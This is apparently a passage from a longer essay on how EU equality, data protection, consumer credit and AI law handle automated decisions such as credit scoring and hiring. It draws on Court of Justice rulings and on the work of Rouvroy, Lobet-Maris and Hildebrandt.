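European equality law makes it particularly hard to excuse a discriminatory decision by blaming software, because it doesn't require an intention to discriminate. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Elisabeth Dekker, whom a Dutch training centre had refused to hire because she was pregnant. The hiring committee thought she was the most suitable candidate, but the centre's insurer would not have covered the cost of her absence. The court held that the centre had discriminated and that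 its liability did not depend on fault. An employer who blames a supplier's software is in much the same position as one who blames an insurer's rules.

Secrecy does not always protect an employer. In the Danfoss case of 1989, which concerned a Danish pay system that employees could not understand, the European Court of Justice ruled that if women showed they earned less than men on average across a fairly large group of staff, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. A Belgian law of 1991 requires administrative authorities to state the legal and factual grounds for decisions about individuals, and saying that a computer produced the result does not meet that requirement.

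These rules refute Rouvroy's claim that the decisions are beyond the reach of the courts, at least for recruitment. Her narrower point about practice remains, since the employer is liable but may have no reasons to give. A hearing that might once have exposed a prejudice now produces statistics. The court can still award damages, but it can't get the manager to explain a judgement he never made, which is a real loss on Rouvroy's view of what hearings are for.

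An applicant also has difficulty finding out that she has a case. The women at Danfoss worked for the company and could compare their pay with their colleagues', while a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. A German firm twice turned down Galina Meister, a software developer, without an interview. The Court of Justice had to decide whether the firm must tell her if it had hired someone else, and on what criteria. It ruled in 2012 that equality law gave her no right to know, although a judge could hold the firm's silence against it. An applicant who suspects that software rejected her would need some other law to find out what it had done with her data.

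## What data protection law does not protect

A rejected applicant in the EU can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It entitles people to ask any organisation what data it holds about them, where the data came from and who has received it. They don't have to say why. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German dentist owed a patient a free copy of the dental records, even though the patient wanted them for a possible negligence claim.

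Rouvroy (2016), in *Des données et des hommes*, doubts that rights of this kind address the main problem. She wrote the report for the Council of Europe committee responsible for Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, was revising the treaty while the EU was finishing the GDPR, and the two texts share most of their principles. Rouvroy wants to keep those principles. Some in the industry wanted to collect data freely and have the law regulate only harmful uses, but she agrees with the regulators, who saw no convincing reason for the change.

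### Data about other people

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Anonymous information falls outside it.

Rouvroy points out that anonymity is hard to achieve. She cites a study of three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with names and card numbers removed. Researchers could single out 90 per cent of these people from the place and time of just four purchases. The risk of re-identification also grows with time, because someone may later combine a data set that is anonymous today with another one. She proposes that anyone who anonymises data should first assess this risk, tell the people concerned and keep the assessment up to date.

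Even perfectly anonymous data can be used to profile other people. A lender can learn from old accounts that people in a certain type of neighbourhood often miss payments, delete the names, and apply the pattern to someone who has never been a customer. For building a profile, "our neighbours' data are as good as our own", in the words of the Council of Europe's English version of the 2016 report. Rouvroy considers giving people rights over their neighbours' data but rejects the idea as unmanageable, because many people could then claim the same record.

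Once a lender applies a pattern to a loan applicant, the pattern becomes information about her, which narrows the gap in protection. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script were the trainee's personal data, and the same reasoning covers a credit score. But the court added that the trainee couldn't use the right to correct data to change his wrong answers. Similarly, a loan applicant can correct a mistaken address, but if she does live in the neighbourhood the pattern describes, she has nothing to correct.

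In September 2025 the court widened the gap a little, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court ruled that coded data are not always personal data, and that their status for a recipient depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. The Board itself could identify them, so it had to tell them at the outset who might receive their comments. If a bank supplied coded customer records to a firm that builds scoring models, the bank would remain bound by the GDPR, but the firm might not be.

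The European Commission wants to write a version of this rule into the GDPR. Under its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. That would make Rouvroy's first gap wider and easier to exploit. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which were considering the proposal, to drop the new definition.

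### Consent to uses nobody has thought of yet

Under the GDPR, organisations must also collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). They must collect no more than they need (data minimisation). Rouvroy thinks mass data analysis directly conflicts with both rules. The usefulness of any item depends on how much other data a company can combine with it, so companies have a reason to keep everything and look for uses later.

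Rouvroy gives the example of a social network whose users had agreed to let it use their data for research and to improve the service. The network then temporarily filtered their news feeds to see whether gloomy posts affected their mood. Rouvroy doubts that the users had meant to volunteer for such an experiment.

Rouvroy has little faith in consent generally. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she explains that people rarely change default settings because they assume that whoever chose the setting knew best, and because companies remind them of the conveniences they would lose. She also cites a 2015 American study, which suggests that people who hand over their data are often resigned to losing control of it and don't consider the exchange a good bargain. She recommends requiring companies to ensure that people decide for themselves. Companies could not offer benefits in return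 for consent or design the page to steer people towards it, and people would have to opt in.

The GDPR requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and in 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. But the GDPR doesn't ban incentives to consent. In 2023 the court even accepted that a social network might, if necessary, charge users who refuse consent an appropriate fee for an equivalent service.

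Better consent would not help a loan applicant much, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A lender can often use the applicant's data without consent by relying on another ground, such as its legitimate interest in avoiding bad debts. Consent is therefore less important than Rouvroy's emphasis on it suggests.

Legislators did take up another of her ideas, that sellers should tell customers when they have adjusted an offer to a profile. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required traders to say so if they personalise a price by automated means. The rule doesn't cover passenger transport, so it wouldn't help the traveller to Pisa.

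### A credit score from data to refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, and the lender buys a score from a credit agency like the one in Rouvroy's example. The agency built its model from the accounts of earlier borrowers. The applicant has no right to see those accounts or to object to the pattern the agency found in them, although the earlier borrowers have rights over their own data as long as the agency can identify them.

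The agency then compares her with the model, based on her address, the shops she uses and the forums she visits. Her rights begin at this stage. She can ask for a copy of the data and the score, find out where the agency got its information and correct mistakes. If the agency relies on its legitimate interests, she can also object to its use of her data, but it may continue if it has compelling grounds.

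Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them, such as a lender's refusal because of a low score. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person speak to a human being, give their point of view and contest the decision.

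Rouvroy expected that giving people a chance to state their point of view would achieve little against a calculation that everyone regards as objective. She also wrote that a clerk who departs from the computer's recommendation works more slowly, can't pass on the blame and has to justify the departure with arguments at least as quantifiable as the prediction. She feared that staff would gradually lose the ability to judge cases for themselves.

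The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule, because an agency could say that it only calculated scores, and a lender could say that its staff made the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used this defence against an applicant who had been refused a loan. It told the applicant the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the score was produced. The ruling narrows the gap considerably and makes it harder for agencies and lenders to shift responsibility to each other. It would not help someone whose lender weighed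 the score seriously alongside her payslips and savings.

A new consumer credit directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, also helps in that case. If a lender's assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain an explanation from a person and ask for a review. The lender must base the assessment on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use social networks as a source. Much of the evidence in Rouvroy's example would not meet these requirements, especially the data about forums and shops.

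The applicant will also want to know why she was refused. Rouvroy called it unrealistic, even paradoxical, to demand the reasoning behind a self-learning algorithm, because such algorithms find patterns that people can neither see nor put into words. She proposed instead a right to have the person who decides justify the decision in terms of the applicant's own situation, which no profile fully describes.

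The Court of Justice has since shown that an explanation need not be so difficult. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

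This deals with the paradox, since people can learn that another postcode would have produced a better score without following every calculation. It still falls short of Rouvroy's proposal, because "You would have got the loan if you had lived two streets away" may be an accurate explanation but is a poor justification, even if it gives the applicant something to dispute.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, narrows the gap further. When a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, significantly affects people, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, but it doesn't entitle people to have the decision changed. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed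 to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that define them, to December 2027.

The digital omnibus would move in the other direction. It would allow a company to automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, though the person affected could still ask for human intervention. It would also let organisations refuse requests for data from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". If a rejected applicant requested her data to look for evidence of discrimination, the organisation might well dispute whether her purpose was data protection.

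Rouvroy wants legal systems to protect reticence through a "meta-right" to disobey the forecast, and enunciation through another to account for oneself. The right to contest a decision partly protects enunciation, but no law obliges a lender to give an applicant the loan, even if she wins every argument. The GDPR contains hardly any equivalent of a right to disobey a forecast. Rouvroy doesn't explain how a court would enforce such a right, and a lender has to forecast something before it lends.

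### When the harm falls on a group

Individual rights are least useful against harm to a group. Rouvroy gives the example of Street Bump, an app that the city of Boston used to detect potholes through residents' phones. People in poor districts had fewer smartphones, so the city would repair their streets less often. The cause was a lack of data about them, so a right to see or erase data would not have helped.

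Rouvroy also sees a problem with equality law. It lists characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin and age, which people recognise in themselves and can organise around. But software that sorts people into clusters creates unnamed groups whose members don't know they belong to them. She therefore wants those who use automated systems to prove that their decisions don't discriminate.

Discrimination law already reached further than Rouvroy acknowledges. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up, too high to read, throughout a mostly Roma district where it suspected tampering. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there and was not Roma, could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. A lender that marked down everyone in such a district would be open to the same kind of claim. As the Danfoss case showed, a claimant with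 enough evidence can already shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Rouvroy's point does hold for clusters that match no protected characteristic, such as people who shop late at night and type slowly.

The committee that received Rouvroy's report took up several of her concerns. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017) advise governments not to limit control over data to control by individuals. Under the guidelines, organisations should assess the effects on society as well as on privacy, involve the groups affected, and, if there are signs of discrimination, show that they have not discriminated. People should be able to challenge a decision before a competent authority. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Germany and Ireland objected to them. The guidelines also call for disclosure of the reasoning behind the processing, which Rouvroy had thought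 unrealistic, and don't require a justification based on the applicant's own situation.

*Du fétichisme de la donnée personnelle* (Lobet-Maris, 2018), a chapter in the same volume as Rouvroy's, explains why people find it so hard to act together. Lobet-Maris, a sociologist at Namur, compares the use of personal data with the rationalisation of factory work, when managers turned workers' know-how into written methods and later into software. Workers knew who was taking their knowledge and could bargain collectively over pay and grades. Today companies extract what people reveal about themselves by seduction, since posting about oneself brings attention from others, and each person consents individually rather than through a collective agreement.

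Karl Marx used "fetishism" to mean mistaking a relation between people for a property of things. Lobet-Maris argues that consent encourages this mistake because people consent to giving up an item of data, when the important issue is the many ways companies then make money from it. People are left with two of the three responses the economist Albert Hirschman described. They can leave, or stay loyal for want of anything better, but they have no effective voice. Rouvroy shares much of this view, but she looks for a remedy in the individual's right to be given reasons, which would still leave each borrower to deal with the lender alone.

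Later law suggests that Lobet-Maris was a little too pessimistic. In 2022 the Court of Justice allowed a German consumer federation to sue Facebook's owner over data protection without a mandate from any particular user. A directive on platform work, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires companies such as food delivery apps to inform workers' representatives about the automated systems that manage them. The directive also supports her analysis, because couriers know which company they work for and can find one another, while people whom a credit model has put in the same cluster cannot find one another.

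### Building in a way to object

The Dutch legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt shares Rouvroy's worry but draws a more practical conclusion. In *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016), she argues that modern law grew out of the printing press. Written rules need interpretation, so people can dispute what they mean. Data-driven systems deal in information and behaviour instead of meaning and action, so she thinks nobody should assume that contestability will survive the change by itself. Lawyers and computer scientists have to learn enough of each other's language to build contestability into the new systems.

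Article 25 of the GDPR applies a modest version of this idea by requiring organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. A lender could go further by designing its software to record what determined each score, show the applicant which changes would have mattered, and let a clerk overrule the result without losing time. This would address Rouvroy's complaint about the clerk more directly than another formal right would.

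But the lender pays for the design of its refusal page. Hildebrandt describes how companies develop websites by showing one version to half the visitors and another to the rest, then keeping whichever gets the better response, usually measured in sales. A lender could test its refusal page the same way and keep the version that led to fewer appeals. The GDPR obliges organisations to make it easy for people to use their rights, but an applicant who sees only one version of the page can't know that a clearer one existed.
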